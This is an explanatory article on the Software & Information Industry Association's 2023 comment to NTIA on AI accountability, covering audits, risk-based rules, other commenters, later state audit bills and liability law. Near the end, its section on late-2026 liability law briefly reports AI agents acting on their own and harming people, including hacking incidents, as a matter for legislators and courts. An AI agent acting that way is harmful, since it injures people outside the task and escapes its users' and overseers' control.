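# The Software & Information Industry Association's comment to NTIA on AI accountability (2023)

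## What did NTIA ask in 2023, and who is SIIA?

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public how audits, assessments and certifications might help with AI accountability, and what part government should play. AI accountability means making those who build or use artificial intelligence answerable for it. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a US trade association, filed a 12-page comment on 12 June. SIIA (2023) urged the government to base its requirements on each system's risk. For high-risk systems, it wanted the agencies that already oversee a field, such as medicine or banking, to decide what developers and users in that field must do.

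The exchange took place about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and members of Congress had introduced several bills, but the United States had no general law on AI.

### An inquiry by an adviser

NTIA is the President's principal adviser on telecommunications and information policy, and it manages the federal government's use of radio spectrum. It can study a subject and make recommendations, but it does not regulate AI companies and cannot license their products, inspect their offices or fine them. It opened its study of AI accountability with a request for comment (RFC), a notice in which a US agency puts questions to the public. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) appeared in the Federal Register on 13 April and contained 34 questions. The public had until 12 June to answer, and SIIA filed its comment that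 day.

NTIA promised a report, not a binding rule, which limited what any comment could achieve. When a US agency proposes a binding rule, it generally has to consider the comments it receives and answer the significant ones, and a company that dislikes the result can ask a court to strike the rule down. An agency writing a policy report has no such duties. Commenters could give officials facts, arguments and wording to borrow, and put their industry's position on the public record, but NTIA did not have to reply. Even if NTIA had adopted SIIA's entire comment, the report would have bound nobody, because anything with legal force had to come from Congress or from an agency with powers of its own. NTIA received more than 1,440 comments and published the report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy*, on 27 March 2024.

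NTIA asked partly because governments had already started to require checks on AI without much agreement on what a good check looks like. It pointed to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of very large online platforms, and to the draft AI Act, which would require assessments of certain high-risk tools before deployment. New York City had passed a law requiring bias audits of some automated hiring tools. For comparison, NTIA looked at financial auditing, where practice is fairly uniform, and at companies' environmental and social reporting, where standards vary a great deal. It expected AI checks to vary too, at least in the near term.

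The agency also listed practical obstacles: too few qualified auditors, too little access to systems and their data, and a shortage of benchmarks. It relayed researchers' concern that an audit with too narrow a scope can create a false sense of assurance. NTIA therefore wanted to know how supposed accountability measures might hide risks, as well as how to get more audits done.

### Three ways to check a hiring tool

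NTIA observed that laws, guidance and academic papers use "assessment" and "audit" in various ways, with no standard definition. To keep the terms distinct, suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and picks the candidates to interview.

A self-assessment is an evaluation by the organisation that develops or deploys the system. For example, a vendor of hiring software might run old applications through it and compare how often it picks men and women. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US employment regulators generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group as evidence of adverse impact. If the software picks 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 35/50, or 70%, which is below that threshold. Unless a law or contract requires the vendor to disclose the result, the vendor may be the only one who ever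 learns of it.

In a third-party audit, an outside body does the evaluation. The auditor might calculate the same ratio, but what else it can examine depends on its access. NTIA distinguished "black box" audits, which outsiders carry out without the company's help, from "white box" audits, in which the company cooperates and opens up its models and processes. Its examples included a 2021 study by Christo Wilson and colleagues, who had substantial access to a candidate-screening tool and tested the claim that it satisfied the four-fifths rule. Another was a 2022 audit by Alene Rhea and colleagues, who examined whether AI personality tests used in hiring work at all and found that employers could not treat them as valid. A product could pass an audit like Wilson's and fail one like Rhea's, because software can select men and women at equal rates without a valid basis for its choices.

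Certification is a statement by an independent body that a system has met set criteria. For the hiring software, the criteria might include a ratio of at least 0.80, certain records, and a way for rejected applicants to reach a person. The vendor could then show the certificate to employers. If the law forbade selling the software without one, the certificate would work as a licence. In question 18, NTIA asked whether developers should release AI systems, especially riskier ones, with quality assurance certifications.

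In practice, the distinction between audits and assessments is not always clear. Companies run internal audits, outsiders carry out assessments, and an audit often covers only a single point in time. NTIA also singled out a data problem with hiring tools. A newly built, custom tool may have no past data to test, and when other firms already use a tool, the vendor may hold data that the audited employer lacks.

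For guidance on what an evaluator should look for, both NTIA and SIIA relied on the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF). The National Institute of Standards and Technology, another part of the Commerce Department, published it in January 2023. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST also lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, including reliability, safety, security, privacy and the management of harmful bias. Use of the framework is voluntary, and NTIA's 2024 report quoted a joint US-EU roadmap's statement that it "is not a compliance mechanism".

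The hiring vendor could use the NIST AI RMF to organise its self-assessment, and an outside auditor could borrow from it, but the framework sets no general pass mark. It also does not specify which systems count as high-risk, a gap that SIIA pointed out. SIIA still wanted the framework, along with NIST's wider work, to be the cornerstone of US policy on AI accountability.

### The 34 questions

NTIA sorted its questions into six groups. It said commenters did not have to answer every question, and asked them to give the number of each one they answered.

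| Questions | Group | What NTIA wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Objectives | What audits, assessments and certifications are for; whether they matter without legal standards behind them; whether some of them hold back innovation |
| 9–14 | Existing resources and models | Which checks are already in use; what AI policy can learn from finance, privacy and cybersecurity; which existing laws work |
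| 15–19 | Accountability subjects | Whom to check along the chain from developer to customer; when and how often; how far risk should decide the matter |
| 20–23 | Inputs and transparency | Which records to keep, and for how long; what stops information from reaching outside examiners; how to report results |
| 24–29 | Barriers | Whether missing federal laws, trade secrets, costs or a lack of benchmarks stand in the way |
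| 30–34 | Policies | What government should do |

The last group of questions matters most for SIIA's filing. In Question 30, NTIA asked in four parts what role government policy should have, "if any". The first part was whether rules should apply sector by sector, across the whole economy, or in some mixture. The second was whether regulation should focus on inputs to audits, such as documentation and testing, on giving auditors and researchers access, or on making accountability measures compulsory. The third was what a federal AI law should contain if one is desirable, who should enforce it, and what resources the enforcer would need. The fourth was what practices government should impose on the AI systems it uses itself.

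The remaining four questions were shorter. NTIA asked in question 31 what government should fund, in question 32 what incentives it should consider, and in question 33 how it could work with companies to encourage good documentation. Question 34 was about uniformity within the United States and between countries, and whether it would be enough for different requirements to be compatible.

### SIIA and its members

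SIIA took its present form in 1999, when the Software Publishers Association merged with the Information Industry Association. The merger helps to explain an unusual mixture of members. By its own count SIIA had over 450 of them in 2023, in academic publishing, education technology, financial information, software and online platforms, data analytics and information services. (A year later, in a press release, SIIA put the figure at "nearly 400" companies and associations.)

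SIIA told NTIA that it was the only association to represent both the firms that develop and deploy AI and the firms that create the information on which AI depends. Their interests can conflict, as when a publisher wants payment for text that a software company wants to use for training. The filing does not discuss copyright. It asks for documentation, risk assessments and transparency "in a manner that protects trade secrets and other intellectual property", a request that both publishers and AI developers can support.

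The filing does not list SIIA's members. It says that many of them were leaders in AI accountability, with a footnote citing AI principles or policy papers from Google, Meta, Adobe and RELX, the information group that owns the publisher Elsevier. The footnote suggests that all four companies were members, though the support for this on their own pages is uneven. Google named SIIA in its 2025 list of the trade associations and other groups to which its US policy team gives the most money. Adobe's Japanese government relations page (*ガバメントリレーション*) includes SIIA, and on its US site Adobe describes itself as a member of the trade groups and non-profits it lists. Meta named SIIA in 2025 under "Third-Party Groups", not under the associations to which it belongs, so it is unclear whether Meta was a member in 2023. RELX's membership is an inference from SIIA's footnote.

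SIIA recommended Google's definition of a high-risk system as "a good starting point". Google had a direct interest in that definition, which would help determine how far any new rules reached, so officials had reason to examine the wording closely. The 2025 list does not prove that Google was paying SIIA in 2023, and a company with an interest in the rules can still write a sound definition.

SIIA had taken positions on AI well before NTIA asked for comments. It published a paper on algorithmic fairness in September 2016 and a set of ethical principles for AI and data analytics a year later. In 2022 it sent comments to three federal bodies, on biometric technologies, on the technology economy and on AI exports. In February 2023 SIIA and the European EdTech Alliance, a group of education technology firms, wrote to the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act.

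SIIA said it had held since at least 2016 that existing laws apply to AI as they do to anything else, and that some gaps remain. Its examples included Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination, which applies whether a manager or a program screens applicants. On this view, an employer that uses the biased hiring software already has a legal problem, even without a new law from Congress. SIIA had taken this position six years before ChatGPT was released, so it was not a response to the alarm over AI in 2023.

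### What the filing covers

The filing has four parts. In the first, on definition, SIIA asks NTIA to adopt wording that US and EU officials had issued less than two weeks earlier. SIIA reads this wording as leaving legal liability out of AI accountability. The second part, on government policy, takes up about seven of the twelve pages. SIIA recommends best practices built on NIST's work, extra measures for high-risk systems, oversight by sector, a coordinating office in the White House and, possibly, a federal law that would displace state laws on the subject (preemption). In a short third part on funding, SIIA asks for money for NIST, other science agencies and a national AI research resource. It also proposes certification programmes to train people to work for the government, not to certify AI systems. The last page covers international alignment and answers question 34. A short summary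 on SIIA's website described the response as focused "first and foremost" on a workable definition and scope, although government policy gets the most space in the filing.

SIIA said that it was responding "largely to questions 30-34", which NTIA's instructions allowed. Its discussion of definition also bears on question 8, and its argument about risk bears on question 17. But SIIA left most of NTIA's questions about how audits work unanswered. It did not say how often systems should be audited, how long developers should keep records, or what would make an auditor independent enough to trust. When NTIA asked what audits and assessments cost and who should pay (question 28), SIIA warned about compliance costs for small and medium-sized firms but gave no figures. NTIA also asked whether trade secrets get in the way of audits (question 27). SIIA wanted trade secrets protected but did not explain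 how an auditor would work around them. Even within questions 30-34, it made no recommendation about the rules government should set for its own AI.

The filing is fairly clear that the agency responsible for employment, working within a federal definition of high risk, should decide whether the vendor's hiring software needs more than a self-assessment. SIIA did not specify what an outside auditor would be entitled to see if the agency called for one.

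## Did SIIA accept third-party audits and mandatory rules?

In its 2023 filing, SIIA accepted mandatory rules for high-risk systems and allowed that these could include third-party audits, but it did not ask any agency to require one. It opposed audit mandates that would treat all AI alike. In 2026, Massachusetts legislators proposed requiring large developers of the most advanced AI to hire outside auditors every year. SIIA opposed that too, arguing that the state lacked the necessary standards and qualified auditors.

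### Most systems and high-risk systems

SIIA expected most AI systems to need only self-assessment and more transparency. It said it was "critical" that all systems follow best practices for testing, evaluation, validation and verification, with documentation and risk assessments where appropriate, but it proposed no penalty for developers that ignored them. It wrote that for most systems "legislation or regulation would do more harm than good". It feared that vague or heavy rules would slow American firms and make it harder for small companies to compete with large ones.

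Under SIIA's approach, developers would take guidance from the NIST AI RMF and technical standards. SIIA was also waiting for NIST's profiles, which adapt the framework to particular uses, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems that it expected in August 2023. It thought a voluntary code of conduct could get the whole private sector to agree to baseline standards. In a letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 7 July 2023, SIIA (2023) wrote, "For most AI systems, we encourage voluntary measures."

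For high-risk systems and uses, SIIA wanted the government to develop guardrails "beyond best practices". Its examples were "more thorough assessments, transparency reports, and audits", and the agency responsible for each field would choose "the right mix". This was a concession, since an agency with that authority could make audits compulsory. But SIIA did not specify that the audits should be external, so an agency could follow its proposal by telling companies to audit themselves.

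### The warning about external audits

SIIA seems much more hostile in one sentence of the filing, where it warns that "one-size-fits-all mandated accountability measures, including external audits" and government approval before sale would hold back productive uses of AI and American innovation. SIIA may have meant that any compulsory external audit is a one-size-fits-all measure and therefore harmful, or it may have objected only to imposing the same audit on everyone.

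The narrower reading fits the rest of the filing better. In the sentence just before, SIIA described a growing consensus that accountability should depend on context and risk. It also gave external audits and premarket approval as examples of the same mistake, yet four pages later it praised one compulsory premarket approval. It called the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review and authorisation of medical devices that use AI "perhaps the most robust process to date" for government oversight of high-risk AI. SIIA would have contradicted itself if it had meant to reject every form of premarket approval, and because it grouped external audits with premarket approval, the same reasoning applies to them.

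Still, the praise for the FDA does not show that SIIA wanted private auditors, because the FDA does the reviewing itself. SIIA also did not recommend that regulators of schools or employers copy the process. In the July letter, SIIA repeated its praise but saw "limited utility" in basing AI governance heavily on the rules of other fields, such as financial services and drug safety, because companies in every sector use AI. The two statements are compatible if SIIA thought the FDA's process worked well for medical devices but was a poor template for AI in general.

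### Where the line falls

The demands on a system would differ greatly depending on whether it counts as high-risk. SIIA recommended starting with Google's definition, which covers systems meant for applications with "a material risk" of "significantly harming" someone or damaging property, or of endangering access to essential services. Each agency would then adapt the definition to its own field.

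SIIA preferred this to the EU's draft AI Act, which presumed that systems in listed categories were high-risk. It objected that such a list would burden low-risk systems that fall into a category. That is a fair criticism of broad categories. But a company can check a list in advance to see whether its system is covered, whereas an agency would have much discretion in interpreting words like "material" and "significantly." Google's definition also omits rights, even though SIIA itself cited a significant risk to someone's legal rights as a reason for stricter measures. An agency could count discrimination as harm to people, but a company might dispute that.

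Consider how three products would fare.

SIIA gives a spam filter as an example of a system that needs little oversight. Its developer would test it, document the results and perhaps publish some of them. The filter might mark an urgent message from a hospital as spam, but it would probably still count as low-risk because nobody intends it for medical use.

SIIA wrote that education warrants extra care but that not every use of AI in education is high-risk. A program that drills vocabulary would probably need only a self-assessment, while one that decides which students a college admits might need much more. A list of high-risk fields that included education could cover both. Under SIIA's scheme the Department of Education would presumably distinguish between them, but in 2023 the department had only issued recommendations on AI in teaching. SIIA wanted agencies to study whether they needed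 further powers. If the department lacked the power to order an audit, admissions software could be classed as high-risk and still not be audited.

Under SIIA's approach, the FDA would still review medical devices, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. It could also ask for an outside audit if it had the authority and thought one useful.

The checks on an AI system would therefore depend largely on what its regulator can already do. Two equally risky systems could face very different checks because one has a stronger regulator.

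### A coordinator and a federal law

SIIA proposed that the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, a small White House office, coordinate the agencies' work and advise them on carrying out the administration's policy. It worried that the office had too little money and staff for the job. In July, SIIA suggested that the office might share the role with the Office of Management and Budget. SIIA did not propose in either document that the coordinator regulate companies.

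SIIA thought agencies could carry out most of its plan without new legislation if Congress gave them enough money. It still saw possible "value in a federal law" that would define high-risk systems, assign them to agencies and write NIST's guiding role into statute. The law would also direct agencies to check whether their existing powers covered the important risks. SIIA did not include an audit requirement in this proposed law.

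SIIA argued that any such law should preempt state law. It pointed to consumer privacy, where Congress had passed no comprehensive law and the states had written their own. It said the resulting patchwork had raised companies' costs and confused consumers. But preemption could leave a gap if Congress displaced a state's audit requirement immediately and the federal agency took years to write its own or decide that none was necessary. SIIA did not propose keeping state rules in force in the meantime.

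### What other commenters wanted

Several business groups were more critical of audits than SIIA was. BSA, a trade association of business software makers including Microsoft, IBM and Adobe, made the most detailed case in its *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy*. It argued that AI auditing was not mature enough to be mandatory. Without common standards, it said, two auditors could measure the same system against different benchmarks. It added that no professional body policed auditors and that a company could choose the one with the most favourable criteria. BSA also warned that auditors might need to see trade secrets or customers' personal data.

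BSA accepted that audits were common in cybersecurity, which has well-established standards and professional norms. Timing was only part of its objection. BSA wrote that companies might hesitate to hire auditors even after someone had set standards and accredited the auditors, because the companies would still have to disclose confidential information.

BSA wanted Congress to require impact assessments instead. Companies that develop or deploy AI for high-risk uses would assess its purpose, data, design and risks themselves, before launch and every year afterwards. They would keep the results confidential but give them to regulators on request during an investigation, and they would certify that they had done the assessments. BSA was more definite about mandatory rules than SIIA, which left the choice to agencies.

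TechNet (2023), a network of technology executives, called it "premature to mandate" independent audits. It noted that AI auditors had no credentialing system like the one in financial services, and claimed that some developers' internal audits "far surpass third-party options". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) had "strong apprehensions" about any third-party audit mandate. It warned that audits and assessments could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a figure it gave no source for, and that this could keep some start-ups out of the market. Because the warning covered assessments too, it is also an argument against the mandatory assessments that BSA wanted.

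On the other side, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, wanted independent third-party investigations and reports. In its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023), EPIC also asked that businesses disclose yearly audits of accuracy, bias and disparate impact, meaning worse results for a protected group, intended or not. It directly rejected SIIA's separation of high-risk systems from the rest, because it would make accountability measures mandatory for whoever is responsible for deploying a system, however sensitive the context.

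EPIC drew on law professor Ari Ezra Waldman's account of privacy law. Waldman argued that when rules are vague and mostly procedural, companies can interpret them in their own favour. They produce risk assessments and policies that shield them from liability, and compliance becomes symbolic. EPIC proposed an auditing standard based on the substance of anti-discrimination law, so that a company could not pass just by completing the paperwork.

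The Center for AI and Digital Policy, another advocacy group, called for mandatory impact assessments, audits and certifications throughout a system's life. According to the summary in CAIDP's *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023), these measures would have "no meaningful impact" without clear legal standards and enforceable remedies. EPIC was warier of certificates because they might lead consumers to think a system was free of risk.

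Each side had some answer to the other. EPIC proposed that the government provide training and auditing staff and pay for independent auditors, to relieve smaller firms of the cost. This would meet much of the Chamber's concern about start-ups if Congress supplied the money. BSA argued that a company could build several layers of independent review into its own assessments. It thought publishing the results would make the assessments less thorough, because staff would prepare them differently for an outside audience.

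The argument about missing standards is stronger for general-purpose models than for hiring software. A general-purpose model has thousands of possible uses, so it is much less clear what an auditor should measure. An auditor of hiring software can at least compare how often it selects men and women, and discrimination law gives a reason to do so. BSA replied that New York City's law on hiring tools had needed several rounds of regulations and used categories that did not match the federal ones. Those problems are a better reason to improve the audit rule than to have none.

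BSA's warning that companies might choose friendly auditors also applies to the internal assessments it proposed. The company would choose the assessor, the criteria and the scope, and the public would normally see only a statement that the assessment was finished. Publicly funded auditors would depend less on the companies they examine. SIIA mostly avoided this dispute by leaving the choice of measures to the agencies.

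### From the 2023 blueprint to the 2026 audit bills

SIIA reused much of the filing in its July 2023 white paper, *Blueprint for Government Oversight and Regulation of AI*, but with firmer wording on federal law. In June, SIIA had seen possible value in such a law. In July, it wrote that a federal law "should provide a baseline structure" for overseeing high-risk systems. It also changed "should" to "must" in its call for federal preemption, and advised against creating a new digital regulator.

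SIIA no longer mentioned audits. It dropped both its warning about external audits and its suggestion that high-risk systems might need some kind of audit, though agencies would still choose the right mix of measures. It wanted legislation to focus on "oversight rather than enforcement" and saw no need for additional enforcement powers. This is hard to reconcile with mandatory requirements, because an agency that can order an assessment but cannot penalise a refusal has little leverage unless an existing law provides the penalty.

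The blueprint was also blunter about general-purpose AI, calling regulation at the development stage "a fool's errand" because these systems have so many uses and were spreading through open-source release. SIIA instead recommended restricting particular harmful uses.

States soon moved to regulate developers anyway. In August 2024, SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association (SIIA and CTA, 2024) asked California's governor to veto SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models. They warned that its "perpetually uncertain liability" would drive innovators elsewhere or weaken them against foreign competitors. The governor vetoed the bill the next month.

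The Massachusetts bill of 2026 would have required large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the bill. The requirement would have begun on 1 January 2027, or 90 days after a developer first qualified as large. In a letter of 1 July, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and SIIA (2026) called the requirement "premature". They wrote that no "credible or standardized ecosystem" existed for such audits, and that there were no broadly recognised certification standards, licences or oversight for auditors.

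CCIA and SIIA asked Massachusetts to find out first whether qualified auditors existed, what standards they would apply, how the state would hold them accountable, and whether it needed to license them. The associations recommended following Virginia, which had told a state department to study whether independent organisations could verify AI systems against safety standards. They did not promise to support a mandate if the answers were favourable.

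SIIA could have opposed the bill on the principles of its 2023 filing, because the bill came from a state and selected developers by their size and type of model, not by the intended use of each system. Instead, its letter argued mainly that auditing was immature, a point BSA and TechNet had stressed in 2023 but SIIA had not. SIIA's earlier warning about one-size-fits-all audits would not have applied well, because the bill required audits only of large frontier developers. For the same reason, the letter's concern for "small businesses and startups" is unconvincing, at least without an explanation of how the costs would reach them.

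The complaint about missing standards is stronger, because a legislature cannot be sure what a favourable report means if auditors use different criteria. But a study alone will not produce auditors, and firms have little reason to train them before anyone has to buy an audit.

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed what DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes as the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. The annual audits apply to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The day after the signing, CCIA and SIIA (2026) sent Massachusetts a second letter, almost identical to the first, opposing an amendment with the same audit requirement. They again offered Virginia and Connecticut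 as models and did not mention Illinois.

BSA also objected to voluntary audits. In August 2026 comments on a California bill, SB 813, it warned that such audits could become "a de facto expectation" and again recommended impact assessments and risk management programmes.

A draft federal bill, GAAIA, would create the kind of oversight that SIIA found missing in Massachusetts. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, the bill would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation set up and run a system of independent auditing organisations. It would authorise $100 million a year for the center. It would also move the center out of NIST and give it a partly regulatory role. This goes against SIIA's 2023 advice that NIST should guide AI policy, which SIIA gave partly because NIST was not a regulator.

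## Why did SIIA want liability kept out of AI accountability?

SIIA asked NTIA to leave liability, the question of who must compensate people harmed by a faulty AI system, out of its work on accountability. SIIA argued that the best available definition of AI accountability did not mention legal liability, so liability belonged in a separate discussion. It did not explain what would go wrong if NTIA took up both subjects together. In 2024 NTIA adopted much the same definition but treated liability as one of the consequences that can hold a company to account.

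### From a definition to an exclusion

SIIA began by complaining that nobody agreed on what accountability meant. It asked whether the word was another name for "trustworthy" or "responsible" AI, and whether it included "enforcement, liability, and redress". The complaint was fair. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi also found in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* that people often define the term too imprecisely, because it can refer to so many values and practices.

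SIIA's solution was the definition in the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, which EU and US officials wrote for the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum for European and American policymakers, and issued on 31 May 2023. It bases accountability on "an allocated responsibility", which can come from regulation, an agreement or delegation, and gives the word two senses. For systems, accountability means that people can trace a system or an action to one particular entity. If hiring software rejects an applicant, for instance, people should be able to tell from the records whose system did it. In governance, accountability is an obligation on a person or organisation to account for its activities, complete its tasks, accept responsibility for them and disclose the results openly. The software's vendor might appoint a manager to answer for its bias tests and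 publish the findings.

SIIA approved of covering both senses and noted that nothing in the definition suggested extending accountability to legal liability or redress for injuries. It called this limit "critical for policy development" and concluded that the two topics were important but "should be dealt with separately".

To support its position, SIIA cited the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that adopted a set of AI principles in 2019. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, the OECD's guidance on one of those principles, describes accountability, responsibility and liability as "closely related yet different". Accountability is an ethical, moral or other expectation that guides conduct and allows people to explain their decisions. After a bad outcome, it also implies acting to get a better one next time. Liability generally means the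 "adverse legal implications" of what someone did or failed to do. Responsibility may be legal or not, and refers to a causal link between an actor and an outcome.

### Does the conclusion follow?

As SIIA said, the OECD distinguished accountability from liability. But distinct things can still need to be addressed together, as speed limits and fines usually are in a policy on speeding. The OECD's guidance doesn't advise policymakers to keep accountability and liability apart, and according to its *AI Risk & Accountability*, one of its expert groups "promotes accountability for harms linked to the use of AI".

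SIIA also relied on the OECD selectively, following it in separating accountability from liability but not from responsibility. The TTC officials had based their definition of accountability on responsibility. SIIA recognized that this departed from the OECD's principles and called the change appropriate.

The TTC definition's omission of liability is also weak evidence for SIIA's position. The drafters worked from an EU text and a US one. The EU text linked accountability to the consequences of one's actions and noted that the law sometimes requires it, citing European data protection law. It added that accountability might also be an ethical standard and "fall short of legal consequences". The US text, which came from an international technical standard, included none of this, and the final wording follows it closely. Dropping the passage about legal consequences slightly supports SIIA's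 view, but the drafters also dropped the passage about purely ethical accountability, and they did not explain either choice.

EU and U.S. officials may have wanted to avoid a disagreement. In the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI*, from December 2022, the two sides acknowledged that they might differ on "possible legal responsibility" for setting up a risk management system, and a shared glossary was an awkward place to settle that. The officials called their list of terms preliminary and left out those that legislators were still defining, including "harm". Liability was not among the terms they postponed, so they may not have considered it. The second edition of the council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* added 13 terms and amended 24, but did not change the entry for accountability.

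The elements the definition does include fit poorly with SIIA's reading. Under the definition, responsibility can rest on regulation, and a company that breaks a regulation can normally expect a legal penalty. It also requires the company to accept responsibility for its activities, and it is hard to see what that means after an injury if compensation is a separate subject.

SIIA's filing has the same problem. One page after excluding liability, SIIA wrote that American law "already provides a baseline for AI accountability" and cited Title VII, the ban on job discrimination, as an example. Title VII works largely through liability, since a rejected applicant can sue, so counting it as AI accountability means counting at least some liability too.

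A better, practical argument for separating the topics, which SIIA did not make, is that leaving liability out could have made an already broad inquiry more manageable. NTIA cannot change liability law, much of which judges develop state by state. It can study how to test hiring software without deciding whether the vendor or the employer should pay for discrimination.

But some questions about audits, such as whether to require disclosure, depend on liability. If an auditor finds that hiring software fails the four-fifths rule and the audit stays confidential, a rejected applicant may never learn that she has grounds to sue. If the vendor must publish the audit, fear of lawsuits may lead it to commission a narrower one next time.

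SIIA represents companies that could be sued over AI, so it had an interest in keeping liability off the agenda. That may have been a motive, but the filing does not show it. SIIA did not propose a liability rule, a shield against claims, or a safe harbour that would protect companies from liability if they followed certain practices. If NTIA had done exactly what SIIA asked, existing liability law would have stayed the same.

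### NTIA's accountability chain

NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) described accountability as a chain that ends in consequences for companies. Developers and deployers first supply information through disclosures, documentation and access to their systems. Evaluators use it for audits, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find flaws) and other tests. The findings then feed into liability, regulation and the market, which hold the company to account.

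An auditor could calculate the hiring software's selection rates from the vendor's records. A rejected applicant could use the audit in court, a regulator could open an investigation, and employers could buy a different product. If none of them can act on the audit, the vendor has produced information without being held accountable.

NTIA accepted the wording that SIIA recommended for defining AI accountability but did not draw SIIA's conclusion from it. NTIA's glossary defines AI accountability as a process of holding entities answerable for the risks or harms of their systems. It describes this as closest to the TTC definition, and a footnote cites SIIA's support for that definition. But the next sentence reads, "Accountability may require enforceable consequences."

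### What commenters said about liability

NTIA found that commenters wanted more clarity about how existing law applies to AI and what new law might look like. Federal agencies had already begun to provide that clarity for existing law. In some cases, the Federal Trade Commission had gotten companies to destroy algorithms they had developed with unlawfully obtained data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had made clear that lenders must explain credit denials even when an algorithm is involved. Neither example settles who should compensate an injured person when several companies contributed to the system.

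AI companies did not want to bear all the responsibility for harm. Anthropic warned that making model developers solely responsible for all potential harms "could hinder progress in AI". Salesforce, which sells customisable business software, argued that its customers decide how to use its tools and know more about the risk to the people affected. The Campaign for AI Safety, by contrast, wanted laws to clarify the joint culpability of AI labs, providers and the businesses that use AI, comparing this to the principle that polluters pay.

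Several other commenters wanted to place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. This is sensible, but it often doesn't identify a single party. The vendor of a hiring tool can retrain its model, while the employer chooses the cut-off score and decides whether a person reviews the rejections.

NTIA asked whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits, to the public as well as to their clients. The Future Society, a non-profit, favoured sharing liability among developers, deployers and auditors. It argued that making auditors solely liable would wrongly assume that they can detect novel risks. It also warned of "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to escape liability. A policy on audits that ignored liability would leave open whether a favourable audit should protect a company in court.

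Commenters also disagreed about whether the country needed new law. The International Center for Law & Economics preferred to examine how AI interacts with each part of existing law rather than create an overarching framework. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, wrote that AI developers and deployers do not always look like the kinds of entities that civil rights and consumer laws have traditionally covered, which helps them claim that those laws do not apply.

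CDT pointed out that victims often lack evidence as well. A rejected applicant may not know that the employer used AI, let alone how the system worked or what data its developer trained it on. Twenty-three state and territorial attorneys general wanted companies to disclose the key elements of high-risk systems so people could judge whether a system was fair. Records can help defendants too. The law firm DLA Piper told NTIA that accountability measures could reduce a company's liability after an accident by showing it had been diligent.

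Few commenters discussed safe harbours. Senator Dick Durbin opposed exempting those who develop, deploy or use AI from liability for the harm they cause. Some commenters wanted protection for researchers, and sometimes auditors, who test systems in good faith. These positions are compatible, because protecting a researcher who exposes a flaw does not protect the company that sold the product.

### What NTIA concluded

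NTIA did not say who should pay. It also left open whether liability should depend on fault or be strict, meaning that a company pays even if it was careful. It wrote that how AI liability would operate was "largely beyond the scope" of its report and that courts, agencies and legislatures would work it out over time. In practice, this was close to what SIIA had asked for.

But NTIA made liability one of its eight recommendations. It wanted federal agencies to work with stakeholders on recommendations for applying existing liability rules to AI and, "as needed, supplementing them". It supported a government meeting of legal experts and others, including affected communities. It also wanted the needs of people bringing legal claims to influence what companies document and what auditors examine. NTIA added that independent evaluation might depend both on exposing auditors to liability and on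 protecting researchers from it.

NTIA recommended only more study, without setting a deadline or naming an agency to lead the work. Under SIIA's definition, a plan for AI accountability would not have included even this recommendation.

### Liability law in late 2026

The question of who pays is now more urgent because AI agents can act on their own and harm people who never used them. The Trump administration prefers to rely on liability. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Legal experts told her that those laws may not be strong enough. Few precedents address who owes damages when an agent causes harm, or how careful a developer has to be. The user's instructions also affect what an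 agent does, which makes blame harder to assign.

Members of Congress made several proposals in autumn 2026. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a "CLAIM Act" that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

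Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a broader draft by Senate negotiators would give AI firms a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable precautions, and would override state AI laws. SIIA has long wanted federal law to override state ones. After winning both houses of Congress in November, Democrats were preparing further bills on company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

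Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) describes state laws from 2025 that created new private rights of action, letting individuals sue over alleged harm from AI.

Courts have also let some claims proceed under older law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against a hiring-software vendor on the theory that the vendor acted as an agent of the employers using its software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed in 2025. Both rulings came early in the cases, and neither decided that the company was liable. A Bloomberg Government commentary, *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, nevertheless warned companies that AI systems can trigger product-liability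 claims and that their supply-chain partners may share the liability. Its title uses "accountability" to include legal liability, which SIIA had hoped to keep out of the term.

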